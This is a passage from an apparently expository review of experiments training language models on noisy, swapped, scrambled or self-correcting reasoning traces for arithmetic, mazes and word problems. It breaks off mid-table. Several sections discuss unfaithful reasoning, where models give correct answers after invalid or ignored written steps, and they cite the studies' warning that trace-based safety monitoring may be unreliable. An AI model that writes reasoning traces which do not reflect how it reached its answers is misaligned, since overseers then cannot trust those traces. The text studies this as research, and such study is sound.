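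The same inequality applies to a model that trains on answers alone, but that model did badly, possibly because whole sums recur much less often than the single-column additions in a trace. If the lengths of the two numbers are independent, 20,000 additions contain about 77,000 columns in which both numbers have a digit. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so each pair appears roughly 770 times in the traces. At 70% noise, the right last digit for a pair's sum appears about 230 times and each wrong digit about 60 times, so the errors average out. Whole sums of long numbers almost never recur, so a damaged answer is usually the only evidence about its sum. The answer-only models also made 100 passes over their data, which gave them more chances to memorize the damaged answers. Recurrence would also explain the weak spots in the other tasks, because hidden additions of several digits repeat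 much less often than single columns.

The straight line may be an artifact of how the models were evaluated. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training data, and Havrilla and Iyer do not specify whether this includes the noise. Suppose the answer-only models were scored against noisy answers, and one of them had learned to add perfectly. A seven-digit answer contains at least one changed digit 87% of the time at 25% intensity, and almost always at 50%. The perfect model's measured accuracy would therefore fall in a nearly straight line as the share of noisy examples rose, and the intensity would hardly matter. Sampling from the model's probabilities would produce a similar line. Either effect should also have hurt the trace models, unless the two groups were scored differently, so this remains a suspicion, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the contrast between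 traces and direct answers.

### Looking back past an error

Havrilla and Iyer give two reasons why training on traces is robust to noise. The first is that models need few traces to learn a procedure, about 1,000 clean ones for addition, so a small amount of good data may be enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also succeeded when no trace was clean. Their main hypothesis is that the model attends to several earlier steps at once and so depends less on any single one. They illustrate it with a linear equation whose third line contains a mistake. The first two lines still point to the right continuation and outweigh the third.

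This is compatible with the calculation above, because the calculation concerns the digit the model has to predict, while attention concerns the text it predicts from. But their experiments do not test the attention hypothesis directly, since they did not change one line of a trace given to a trained model to see whether it ignored the change. They also never put noise in the question, so the model may have relied on the two original numbers more than on several earlier steps. Varying how often each digit pair appears, while holding the noise constant, would test the recurrence explanation. Systematic errors, such as a carry that is always missing, would be a harder test for both explanations.

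In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a 10.6-million-parameter network from scratch on clean three-digit sums with the answers written backwards, units first. They then gave it the start of an answer with two random wrong digits and asked for the third. It was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. The network evidently took the two digits to add from the question and used the wrong answer digits only to judge the carry. When answers were written in the usual order, the wrong digits lowered accuracy to 50%, and the errors were often larger. So a transformer can continue correctly after wrong tokens, but how well it does so depends on whether the layout gives it a simple calculation to fall back on.

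### Errors that later steps build on

Propagating noise was much more destructive. In every training trace, Havrilla and Iyer changed digits of newly created traced integers while the program was running. At intensities above 0.5, accuracy was zero on every task. In the median task, the model could not reliably halve a number once the intensity passed 0.3, and it did not learn when to halve.

They explain this with the attention hypothesis. After a propagating error, all later lines are unreliable, so the model has few correct steps to look back to. The noise can also make a trace much longer. However, noise of the same intensity doesn't always corrupt a trace to the same extent, because one early propagating change alters many later digits. A trace with 30% propagating noise may differ from the clean version in far more than 30% of its digits. The comparison shows that a given rate of propagating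 errors does more harm, but not that a propagating error is worse than the same number of wrong digits scattered at random.

The most-likely-digit argument makes the collapse harder to understand. If noise changes a carry of 1 to 4, the next step correctly adds the 4, because a sound procedure copies the carry from the line above. A model could in principle learn valid steps from such traces and then apply them to clean questions.

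*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) analyses such a case using a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of selected bits are 1. The trace updates the parity one bit at a time, and an error in any update can affect the rest. If each of 100 updates has a 1% chance of flipping the parity, the final answer is wrong about 43% of the time, which is close to chance. Learning from answers alone then becomes very difficult. But 99% of the updates follow correctly from the line before, so a learner that uses the steps still has good data.

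The harm an error does may therefore depend on whether the lines after it still follow from it. In Havrilla and Iyer's traces, hidden calculations could break this connection. If a visible line depends on four hidden numbers, each with a 50% chance of being altered, it comes out as it should only about 6% of the time. Havrilla and Iyer do not report how often this happened. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a theoretical study of students that imitate a noisy teacher, includes an experiment on running sums with a deliberately pessimistic version of its noise model. In that experiment, the teacher stays in a faulty state after making an error, so the error can affect the rest of the trace. As an alternative to training on a fixed set of such traces, the paper studies on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own steps and the teacher gives feedback on them.

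### The same noise in GPT-4's prompt

Havrilla and Iyer also put their traces into prompts with six demonstrations. With clean traces, GPT-4 scored 92% on ten-digit addition, 37% on medians of five numbers and 27% on multiplication. GPT-3.5 scored zero on all three, so they did not test it with noise.

GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell linearly to zero as the share of demonstrations with changed digits rose. Its accuracy on medians fell to 20%, the same as picking one of the five numbers at random. Propagating noise destroyed performance on both tasks even when only a small share of the demonstrations contained it. Deleting lines was less harmful. Accuracy fell and then recovered as more demonstrations lost lines. It recovered because GPT-4 can add long numbers without writing out the steps, and with 90% of the lines missing, the demonstrations mostly required it to do that.

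These results seem to contradict the experiments on invalid natural-language demonstrations, in which accuracy often fell only slightly. Havrilla and Iyer attribute the difference to the model's familiarity with the task. The model already has the skills it needs for word problems, but it can learn the unusual procedure in their traces only from the demonstrations.

That is plausible for the layout of the traces, but not for addition itself, which GPT-4 could do without them. GPT-4 would have done better to ignore the noisy demonstrations, but it continued the pattern. The number of examples may also matter. A fine-tuned model can average the errors over thousands of traces, while a prompted model has only six, in which many digit pairs may appear once or not at all. The noise could also change the answers in the demonstrations, whereas most of the invalid arithmetic demonstrations in Wang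 and colleagues' study ended in the right answer. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), a mathematical analysis of prompting with demonstrations, likewise finds that performance is especially sensitive to errors in the intermediate steps.

### Right answers from ignored steps

A model can answer correctly after training on noisy traces without having learned from the steps. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained their small network on three-digit additions with short traces giving the digit sum and carry for each column. They replaced the digit sums, the carries or both with random values, but left the final answers correct. The network needed 2,000 examples to reach 100% accuracy with clean traces, and more with randomized ones, but it still got there.

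The most-likely-digit argument can't explain this result, because a random digit sum is no more likely to be the right value than any particular wrong one. The network must have learned addition from the question and the correct answer. Lee and colleagues conclude that it gradually learned to disregard the noisy steps. Those steps may still have provided extra computation, since the same network never reached 100% when it trained on plain sums. The correct answers also explain why this network could learn with completely random steps, while Pythia failed to learn at 90% noise. In Havrilla and Iyer's data, the answers were as noisy as the steps, which left Pythia nothing to learn from.

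Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested directly whether a model uses the steps it writes. They trained small transformers from scratch on two million problems such as 2 × 9 − 19, with arithmetic modulo 97. The trace for this problem contains one intermediate step, 18 − 19, and the answer is 96. They added local noise to some training examples by replacing the computed number in the step, such as the 18 here, with a random number while keeping the correct answer. After training, they replaced the number in the model's own step and checked whether its answer changed.

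Below a critical noise level, the model calculated its answer from the written step, so changing the step changed the answer. It did this even when the step was slightly less reliable than the question. Above that level, the model skipped the step and calculated the answer from the question. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute the model's reliance on the less reliable step to a preference for simple rules, since calculating the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. When they added a third operation to the question, the models relied on the step more.

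At moderate noise, a single model passed through both modes. It first learned the format, then relied on the step, then used both the step and the question, and finally skipped the step. Its uncertainty about the answer rose temporarily in the mixed phase, which the study interprets as implicit self-verification. That interpretation may be too strong, because a model using two conflicting sources should become less certain whether or not it is checking anything.

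This experiment shows a gap in the Pythia results. Havrilla and Iyer measured accuracy but did not alter the trained model's steps, so they can't rule out that noisy training taught it to rely more on the question. This is possible for addition, since the no-trace baseline shows that the model can do most sums directly.

### Steps that are facts

Column addition follows one rule, but many reasoning steps depend on separate facts. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, used an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations to study such steps. The questions resemble "What natural feature does the country with Lima as its capital have?" The trace first names the intermediate entity, Peru, and then the answer, the Andes. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on single facts and two-step traces, then tested it on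 new questions, some with pairs of relations it had seen together in training and some with pairs it had not.

The noise replaced an entity with a random one in some of the two-step traces and left the single facts clean. If it replaced only Peru, the trace still ended in the right answer. The figures are accuracy in percent after 20,000 training steps.

| Noisy traces | Second step wrong, familiar pairs | Second step wrong, new pairs | First step wrong, familiar pairs | First step wrong, new pairs |
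|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.0 | 97.8 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| 20% | 95.1 | 77.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 86.6 | 49.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

Without noise, the model scored 100% on familiar pairs and 99.4% on new ones. A few wrong answers in the training data did little harm, but making 5% of the intermediate entities wrong halved its accuracy. Corrupting both steps was about as harmful as corrupting only the first. This is the reverse of the addition result, because here a small amount of local noise badly hurt the model even though its training answers remained correct.

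How often a step recurs in the training data explains part of the difference. In the main dataset, each first step appears in only about seven two-step traces, whereas a pair of digits is repeated hundreds of times. But the majority of seven copies would nearly always be correct with 5% noise, so the model must not have simply learned the majority answer. Yao and colleagues followed one wrong answer back to a single noisy trace that had the same entity and first relation but a different second relation. The model had learned the false entity from that trace and used it to answer a related question, yet it still gave the right entity when asked for that fact alone. They conclude that errors in intermediate steps have a greater impact, but this describes the gap between the first and second steps without explaining it.

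Noise did much less harm in their test on GSM8K. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model with about three billion parameters, on solutions to math problems in which they had changed the results of calculations or replaced them with dots, while keeping the final answers correct. Accuracy was 69.4% with clean solutions and 68.8% at a noise rate of 100%, compared with 19.2% for training on answers alone. But the noise tests lasted only 1,000 training steps, which was enough to raise accuracy from 14.6% to 69.4% with clean solutions. The model probably knew most of the mathematics already and was learning to write out solutions, which would explain why wrong numbers barely lowered its accuracy.

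### Bounds on learning from noisy steps

Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the generalization error, the gap between a model's error on the test distribution and on its training data:

error ≤ √( (2R²/N) × [(1 − ξ) D(test‖clean) + ξ D(test‖noise)] ).

Here N is the number of training examples, R limits how widely the loss can vary, ξ is the share of noise, and D measures how far the test distribution is from the clean or the noisy training distribution. More noise raises the upper limit on the error if the noisy distribution is further from the test distribution than the clean one is. But the upper limit can rise without the actual error rising. And because the formula treats noise as a single share, it doesn't explain why noise in the first step is so much worse than noise in the second.

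*CoT Information* (2025) considers how much a noisy example helps a learner to choose between possible rules. With probability e, the noise replaces the entire trace and answer with a random alternative from N possibilities. The usefulness of an example then depends on

(1 − e) log(1 + N(1 − e)/e).

For 1,000 possibilities, this factor is 11.4 at 1% noise, and the same formula gives 1.8 at 70%. Noise slows learning, but the factor reaches zero only when every example is random, which agrees with the gradual effects in the addition experiments.

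*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) proves a much stricter limit on noise. The task is also parity, but the trace combines the k relevant bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value remains. The noise flips some of the intermediate values in the training data. Training tolerates only a share of damaged samples on the order of 1/k, which shrinks as k grows. The most-likely-value argument would allow any flip rate below 50%, since there are only two possible values. In one version of the task, the training inputs reveal which bits are relevant, and a one-layer transformer can learn the parity directly after a single update, so training with traces can do worse than training without them.

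The difference from the addition results may come from how the model learns each step. In Yin and colleagues' setting, every step has its own attention weights, so what the model learns at one position doesn't help at another. An ordinary transformer uses the same weights throughout the trace. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) relies on this sharing for its bound, which pools the training samples from all steps. With pooling, a clean example of 9 + 7 in the units column can correct a damaged one in the thousands column, but facts about other cities don't help correct a wrong fact about Lima.

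## Training from scratch on swapped and scrambled traces

A trace with 70% of its digits changed is still paired with the right sum, so a model can recover the correct steps from enough examples. It can't do that with a swapped trace, which comes from a different problem. In one study, models trained on swapped traces nevertheless solved mazes as well as models trained on correct ones. In another, models trained on swapped traces did worse on iGSM word problems than a model trained without traces. The results conflict even though both studies trained their models from scratch and share two authors, Vardhan Palod and Subbarao Kambhampati.

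### Mazes paired with the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The model takes the start, the goal and the walls as input and outputs a sequence of moves. An answer is correct if every move leads to a free neighbouring cell and the last one reaches the goal, even if the path isn't the shortest.

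The traces are records of *A\* search* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method of finding shortest paths. The program keeps an open list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. For each cell n on the list it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) estimates the number of steps left. The estimate here is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The program repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f, moves it to a closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows the steps back to the start to get the path. The trace records every cell that the program adds or closes. An entry such as "create 4 7 c2 c5" means that cell (4, 7) is two steps from the start and an estimated five from the goal. A checking program can replay a model's trace and find the first illegal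 operation.

The models had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. To make the swapped dataset, the researchers kept each maze with its correct path but reassigned the traces at random. Some models trained on loop-free mazes from Wilson's algorithm. Others trained on grids with 30% to 50% of the cells randomly turned into walls, where loops are possible. The test sets added two more loop-free types, Kruskal and depth-first, and cave-like mazes carved by a random walk called a "drunkard's walk". The table shows the percentage of mazes solved.

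| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

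On Wilson mazes, training on swapped traces helped as much as training on correct ones, although none of the traces that the swapped models wrote were valid. The result also held in repeat runs of the random-wall models. For example, with different starting weights, the swapped model solved 87.8% of the drunkard's walk mazes, while the model trained on correct traces solved 66.3%.

Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that swapped traces did better out of distribution, but the random-wall model trained on swapped traces was also 33 points ahead on random-wall mazes, so its advantage isn't specific to unfamiliar mazes. The comparison also has no answers-only baseline for random-wall training, so these figures can't show how much of the 95.4% on drunkard's walk mazes is due to the traces.

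According to *Beyond Semantics*, wrong traces can beat correct ones because traces have to be consistent, not correct. The evidence is a test with 50,000 Wilson mazes and different shares of swapped traces. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but with every trace swapped it rose to match or exceed the accuracy with correct traces. This fits the consistency explanation, but the lower accuracy on mixtures could also arise because the model has to learn two ways of answering, one that uses the trace and one that doesn't, with fewer examples of each.

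A more mundane possibility is that correct traces are hard to write. A model trained on them must produce a search that fits the maze it is given, often thousands of tokens long, whereas a model trained on swapped traces can write any search of the usual form and then answer. The error counts support this explanation. Across all five test sets, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% from its swapped counterpart. For the Wilson models, the figures were 36% and 10%. Models trained on correct traces also often kept writing up to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a solution. If such breakdowns explain the gap, it provides little evidence about whether the content of a well-formed trace helps.

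Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with about eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search written in English. On Wilson mazes the model scored 99.7% when trained on answers only, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On depth-first mazes it scored 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so correct traces helped by 21 points and swapped traces did slightly worse than none. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their others, but the comparison with answer-only training suggests otherwise. They acknowledge that Qwen may have learned to solve mazes before the experiment.

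### Word problems paired with the wrong solution

Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models on iGSM problems requiring up to 15 operations, a setting Ye and colleagues had also used to test retry data. Each model saw about 51 million freshly generated problems, and only the traces differed between models.

For the scrambled traces, the researchers shuffled all the tokens of the opening sentences together as a single block. Because they scrambled only whole sentences, the nominal 10%, 30% and 50% came to an average of 21%, 29% and 45% of the tokens, respectively. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

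| Training trace | op up to 15 | op 15 | op 20 | op 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

No trace from the swapped or scrambled models passed the checker. A model that writes only irrelevant solutions got 81.7% accuracy, which is unremarkable given that the model with no trace got 87.6%.

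Both averages are high because nearly half of the problems in the first column need four operations or fewer, and both models solve practically all of those. On longer problems the two models fail in much the same way, but the swapped one fails sooner. At seven operations it scored 82.3%, and the model with no trace scored 94.4%. At ten the scores were 36.6% and 58.2%, while the clean model was still at 100%. The swapped model didn't beat the one with no trace at any number of operations. From 20 operations upwards, both are close to the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering 0.

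Luck is unlikely to explain the six-point gap, because four swapped models, including two whose traces had the same number of operations as the real solution, all scored between 79.9% and 81.7%. But there was only one no-trace model, so some of the gap could still be luck. A swapped trace may do harm because the model has to use some of its capacity to predict text unrelated to the question, though the experiments don't test this.

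The swapped model writes useless traces. For the Newt Nook problem, about Gila monsters and skinks, it wrote that the ingredients of canned peas were 0, and then that two quantities about canned broth were 0. It then gave the correct answer, 7. It wrote nearly the same trace for a problem about the bones of a shark and again answered correctly. Next-token training should produce this behavior, because if the question doesn't help predict the trace that follows, the most probable trace is the same for every question. Such a trace holds no information about the problem, so the model must work out the answer without it.

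### What survives in a scrambled opening

Scrambling the first 10% did no harm. The two extra points at op 23 are not evidence of a gain, because two clean models trained with the same recipe differed by ten points there. One possible reason scrambling did no harm is that a correct trace has to start with a quantity that depends on no other. This is often a number stated in the problem, so the model can look it up again.

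Scrambling the first 30% destroys more than such copied numbers, but the model still kept 68% of the benefit of a clean trace at op 15, or (74.9 − 24.7) / (98.8 − 24.7), and 39% at op 20. With half of the sentences scrambled, it kept a quarter of the benefit at op 15 and almost none at op 20.

The scrambled block is unreadable but still has meaning. In one example, a model trained with 30% scrambling wrote a jumble of words, letters and numbers, then ordinary sentences. Two of the sentences used the values B = 13 and K = 22, which nothing legible had defined. Both values were correct and needed for the problem, so the model must have calculated them while it wrote the block or soon after. In another problem, the model took 5 from the block where it needed 14. Its later arithmetic was correct, but it answered 19 instead of 10.

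So a model can use an opening that preserves intermediate results even without the sentences around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this with experiments in which removing everything except numbers and symbols from a trace had little effect on performance. It concludes that the main function of a trace is to store intermediate results. Scrambling weakens the link between each value and its name, and a longer block has more values for the model to confuse.

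At still higher levels of scrambling, accuracy on long problems fell almost to zero. But those scores don't measure reasoning well, because on out-of-distribution problems the models mostly failed to stop writing. The scrambling reordered individual tokens, whereas some experiments on large pretrained models shuffle whole steps.

### True steps that the question doesn't need

Ye and colleagues found that iGSM models write the shortest possible solutions, and took this as a sign that the models plan which quantities they need. But all of their training traces were also as short as possible, so Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, needed or not. At op 15, only 40% of the traces this model wrote had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Since 38% of the problems at that level contain no unneeded quantities, the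 new model left out almost nothing.

These padded traces are valid, and they seem to have helped on the longest problems. Two models trained on them scored 69% and 67% at op 23, while three models trained on clean traces scored between 47% and 59%. The padded-trace models probably did better because they had practised on longer derivations. Op counts only the necessary operations, so a padded trace for a problem with op 15 may contain 18 steps or more.

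Another test kept the text of a problem but asked about a different quantity. In the training problems, the question is always about the last quantity in the chain, so a model that works through to the end appears to select only what it needs. When the question was about an earlier quantity, the share of correctly answered problems whose traces had unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at op 20. In a version with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The extra steps nearly always led towards the answer to the original question. Puduppully and colleagues write that minimality "fails" here, which is a strong word when over 90% of the traces still had no unneeded steps, but they are right that short traces alone don't prove planning.

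### Why mazes and word problems gave different results

The no-trace baseline suggests that swapped traces work on iGSM in distribution because a 12-layer network can solve short problems without written steps. That doesn't explain the maze results. The model trained from scratch on answers alone solved only 10% of mazes, and adding irrelevant search traces to the training data raised that to 83%.

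Extra computing time is an obvious possible explanation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* tested this with the 3SUM task, in which the model reads a list of short digit strings and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, modulo 10. For the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 do. With twelve strings of three digits each, a small transformer that answered directly got 66%, which is close to chance. A model that had a row of dots before the answer got 100%, although the direct model made five times as many passes over the training data.

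The dots helped only under narrow conditions. They helped when half of the training examples had real traces that listed the sums of pairs, each of which the network can calculate independently. When every training example had dots, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than answering directly. When the real traces consisted of steps that depended on earlier results, eight of nine models gained nothing from dots. A dot gives the network room for another calculation in parallel, but it doesn't record a result that the next calculation can use.

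These limits fit iGSM well. A problem with op 15 can require a long chain of dependent steps, and a swapped trace records none of their results. So we would expect the extra tokens not to help much, and this was the case even when the swapped trace had the right number of operations.

For the mazes, extra computing time is a plausible explanation, but the evidence is less clear and nobody has tested it directly. The network might run much of a search in parallel while it writes the irrelevant one. Qwen3-8B solved almost every Wilson maze with no trace, so a network can do the search without writing it down, although Qwen is a far larger model. But on 3SUM the models learned to use dots only from real traces, and the models trained on swapped maze traces never saw a trace that matched its maze. Models trained on the mixed datasets did see some matching traces, and their accuracy went down.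 The obvious test would be to train a maze model with dots of the same length as the traces.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* also reported that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, got no benefit from filler. Newer models do benefit somewhat. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 61% to 70% on questions that require finding a fact and then picking out one of its letters. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

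The two studies also made their swaps differently. All mazes share one grid, so a swapped search still refers to cells that exist, whereas a swapped iGSM solution may be about things its problem never mentions. Each maze also kept its wrong trace for about four passes through the data, while iGSM problems never recurred. The available checks did not vary either of these features. A new random reassignment barely changed the maze results, and matching the number of operations barely changed the iGSM results.

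Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the type of difficulty. The unfamiliar mazes have a new layout on a grid of the same size, but harder iGSM problems require more steps in sequence, and for those the content of the trace becomes important. Their accuracy figures by number of operations support this. The maze study could have provided a second test, because it included mazes that need longer searches. A model trained on correct search traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range but only 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. The maze researchers didn't report how a model trained on swapped traces did on these longer searches. If the explanation is right, that model should have lost its advantage on them.

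On balance, the data show that swapped traces do not improve iGSM accuracy, and that the content of the trace matters more as the number of steps grows. The large gain in the mazes remains unexplained. Extra computing time is the best guess, and the method of swapping is the least supported explanation.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

The studies agree more closely that models trained only on valid traces also write invalid ones, and do so more often when a problem is harder than those in training. For the clean iGSM model, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace at op 15, 7.5% at op 20 and 31.6% at op 23. Training for twice as long made little difference. Validity also declined for the maze model tested on longer searches, where 87.9% of correct paths followed a valid trace at lengths seen in training and 51.8% did at the longest.

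The counts for the 4,096 iGSM problems at op 23 are worth reading in both directions.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace valid** | 1,626 | 109 |
| **Trace invalid** | 750 | 1,611 |

The 31.6% is 750 of the 2,376 right answers. The answer was right after 94% of the valid traces and only 32% of the invalid ones, so a valid trace is still good evidence of a right answer, though the reverse inference is weaker.

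Many of the 750 invalid traces were close to valid. In 352 of them the checker couldn't parse some part, for example because the model wrote a capital U for a quantity it had defined as u. Another 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these 384, the mistake didn't change the value. One trace, for instance, used an owl's cells where the problem specified the owl's organs, and both were 0. In another 119, the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. iGSM has an unusual number of zeros and allows only 23 values, so a wrong step is less likely to change the result than in ordinary arithmetic, and the 31.6% shouldn't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

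In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) looked for the same gap in question answering. They fine-tuned pretrained models with one to two billion parameters, so the models' prior skill may have affected the results. In one example, the passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers, and the question is where else he worked during his time at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace gives the question type, "during", and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make a verifiably wrong trace, the researchers chose the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct answer.

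After training on wrong traces, Llama-3.2-1B labeled this an "overlap" question and quoted a job at an air force college in 1959, but it still answered with the museum. Across the study, wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy, and correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. But these tasks need little calculation, and the answer is usually somewhere in the passage. Qwen3-1.7B reached 60% on the employment questions after training on answers alone, up from 6% before training. A model that can find the answer directly doesn't need a trace, as with the short iGSM problems.

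Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on traces to monitor a model's safety is unwise until there is better evidence that the traces correspond to its internal computation. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can still be useful, but warn that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks may not be on harder ones. They add that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they did not measure whether any trace faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer.

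## Pretraining on mistakes followed by their corrections

Unlike noisy, swapped or scrambled traces, retry data marks each error with a retraction. When Ye and colleagues pretrained models on retry data in Part 2.2, accuracy on the longest problems in one version of iGSM rose from 78% to 94%.

The work started from the observation that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could correct some mistakes when told its answer was wrong but hadn't corrected them right after writing them. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, box L weighs 2 pounds on its own and contains box K, which contains an 8-pound box. GPT-4o left out K, gave the weight of L as 2 pounds and calculated a total of 80 pounds for the outermost box. When the researchers replied that this was wrong, it recalculated L as 10 pounds and reached the correct total of 120. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have seen too few examples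 of mistakes followed immediately by corrections. People who notice an error in an article delete it, so the published text contains only the corrected sentence.

GPT-4o was too unreliable to write the missing examples. When asked to check its first line against each sentence of the problem, it still wrongly gave L's weight as 2 pounds. The researchers therefore used iGSM, where a program can insert mistakes and always correct them.

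### False starts at a fixed rate

The program imitates the most common iGSM mistake, starting on a quantity too early. Before each sentence of a solution, with a probability called the *retry rate*, it picks a quantity that can't be calculated yet, writes the opening words of its definition and adds the "go back" token. A retried trace for the Newt Nook problem might run:

> Define Newt Nook's Skink as (go back). Define Newt Nook's Gila Monster as a; so a = 13. Define Newt Nook's Animal as (go back). Define Newt Nook's Skink as b; so b = 4 + a = 4 + 13 = 17. Define Newt Nook's Animal as c; so c = a + b = 13 + 17 = 7.

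After each false start the program draws again with the same probability, so several can come before one sentence. At a retry rate of r, the average number per sentence is

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r),

or 0.25 at a rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. These are mild errors, because no wrong number enters the trace and no later step builds on the mistake.

All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with a higher retry rate in their data trained on fewer problems. If they learned nothing from the false starts, they should have done slightly worse.

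Ye and colleagues used the medium and hard versions of iGSM, each with the question placed either before or after the problem text. The table gives percent accuracy on the longest test problems (op 23 for medium, op 32 for hard). The last column averages accuracy over all the test sets, including easier ones.

| Retry rate | Medium, question last | Medium, question first | Hard, question last | Hard, question first | All tests |
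|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 91.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 93.3 |
| 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.9 |
| 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| 0.4 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 97.5 |

The clean models already scored above 99% on problems no longer than those in training, so nearly all of the gain is out of distribution. At a rate of 0.5, accuracy also rose by 4 to 8 points when the researchers kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity.

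Ye and colleagues conclude that, within a reasonable range, more mistakes are better. The trend is clear, though not perfectly steady. In the hard version with the question first, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.3% as the mistake rate rose from 0.2 to 0.4, then recovered. Chance variation between training runs could explain this dip, since two of the clean iGSM models that Puduppully and colleagues trained with a single recipe differed by ten points at op 23. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gains of 8 to 16 points in all four versions.

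### What the models write

Loss masking made almost no difference to accuracy, even though it avoids training the model to produce the false starts. At a rate of 0.5, the average over all tests was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without, and at lower rates the two were within 0.2 points of each other. On individual test sets the difference was up to about five points, with masking better on some and worse on others.

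Masked retry data also still teaches the model more than the correct steps, contrary to the objection to masking. The mask covers the words that name the wrong quantity but leaves the "go back" token in the loss, so the model still learns to write that token after a quantity that isn't ready to be computed.

Even without masking, the models rarely copied the false starts. One printed solution, for a problem with op 21, has 18 sentences and would contain 4.5 false starts on average at a rate of 0.2. Yet the model trained at this rate averaged fewer than 0.3 retractions per solved problem, even at op 32. This agrees with the argument about the most probable token, because 80% of the training sentences begin correctly and the errors are spread over many quantities.

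At a rate of 0.5, the habit did carry over. On the longest tests, models trained without masking made 2.3 to 3.7 retractions per solved problem, and masking lowered this to 0.2 to 0.4. So masking makes the solutions tidier without changing how often they are right.

### Detecting a mistake and correcting it

A model trained only on clean traces has no "go back" token, but its internal state may still differ after a mistake. Ye and colleagues tested this with a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the activity in a network's last layer. They gave the model a problem and a partial solution ending in "Define X as", and trained the probe to predict whether X could be calculated next. They froze the model's weights apart from a small adjustment to its embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

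The probe was 99% accurate, even on problems with op 32, but that figure covers all the quantities in a problem, most of which are easy to classify. The probe flagged the model's own first mistake only about 60% of the time. It seldom flagged a quantity that was ready, so the signal is real, but it is much weaker when the model makes a mistake, which is when it would be useful.

Ye and colleagues call the signal "regret" and suggest a reason for its timing. Before the model names a quantity, it has to process all the candidates at once. After naming one, it can attend to that quantity's inputs and is more likely to detect that an input is missing.

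They then used the probe to guide generation. Whenever it flagged a sentence, a program deleted the sentence and the model sampled a new one, up to ten times per solution. They compared this with *beam search*, which follows several partial solutions at once and keeps the most probable, and with a perfect detector that used the problem's dependency graph to determine which quantities were ready. These are the results at op 23 in the medium version with the question last.

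| Method | Accuracy (%) |
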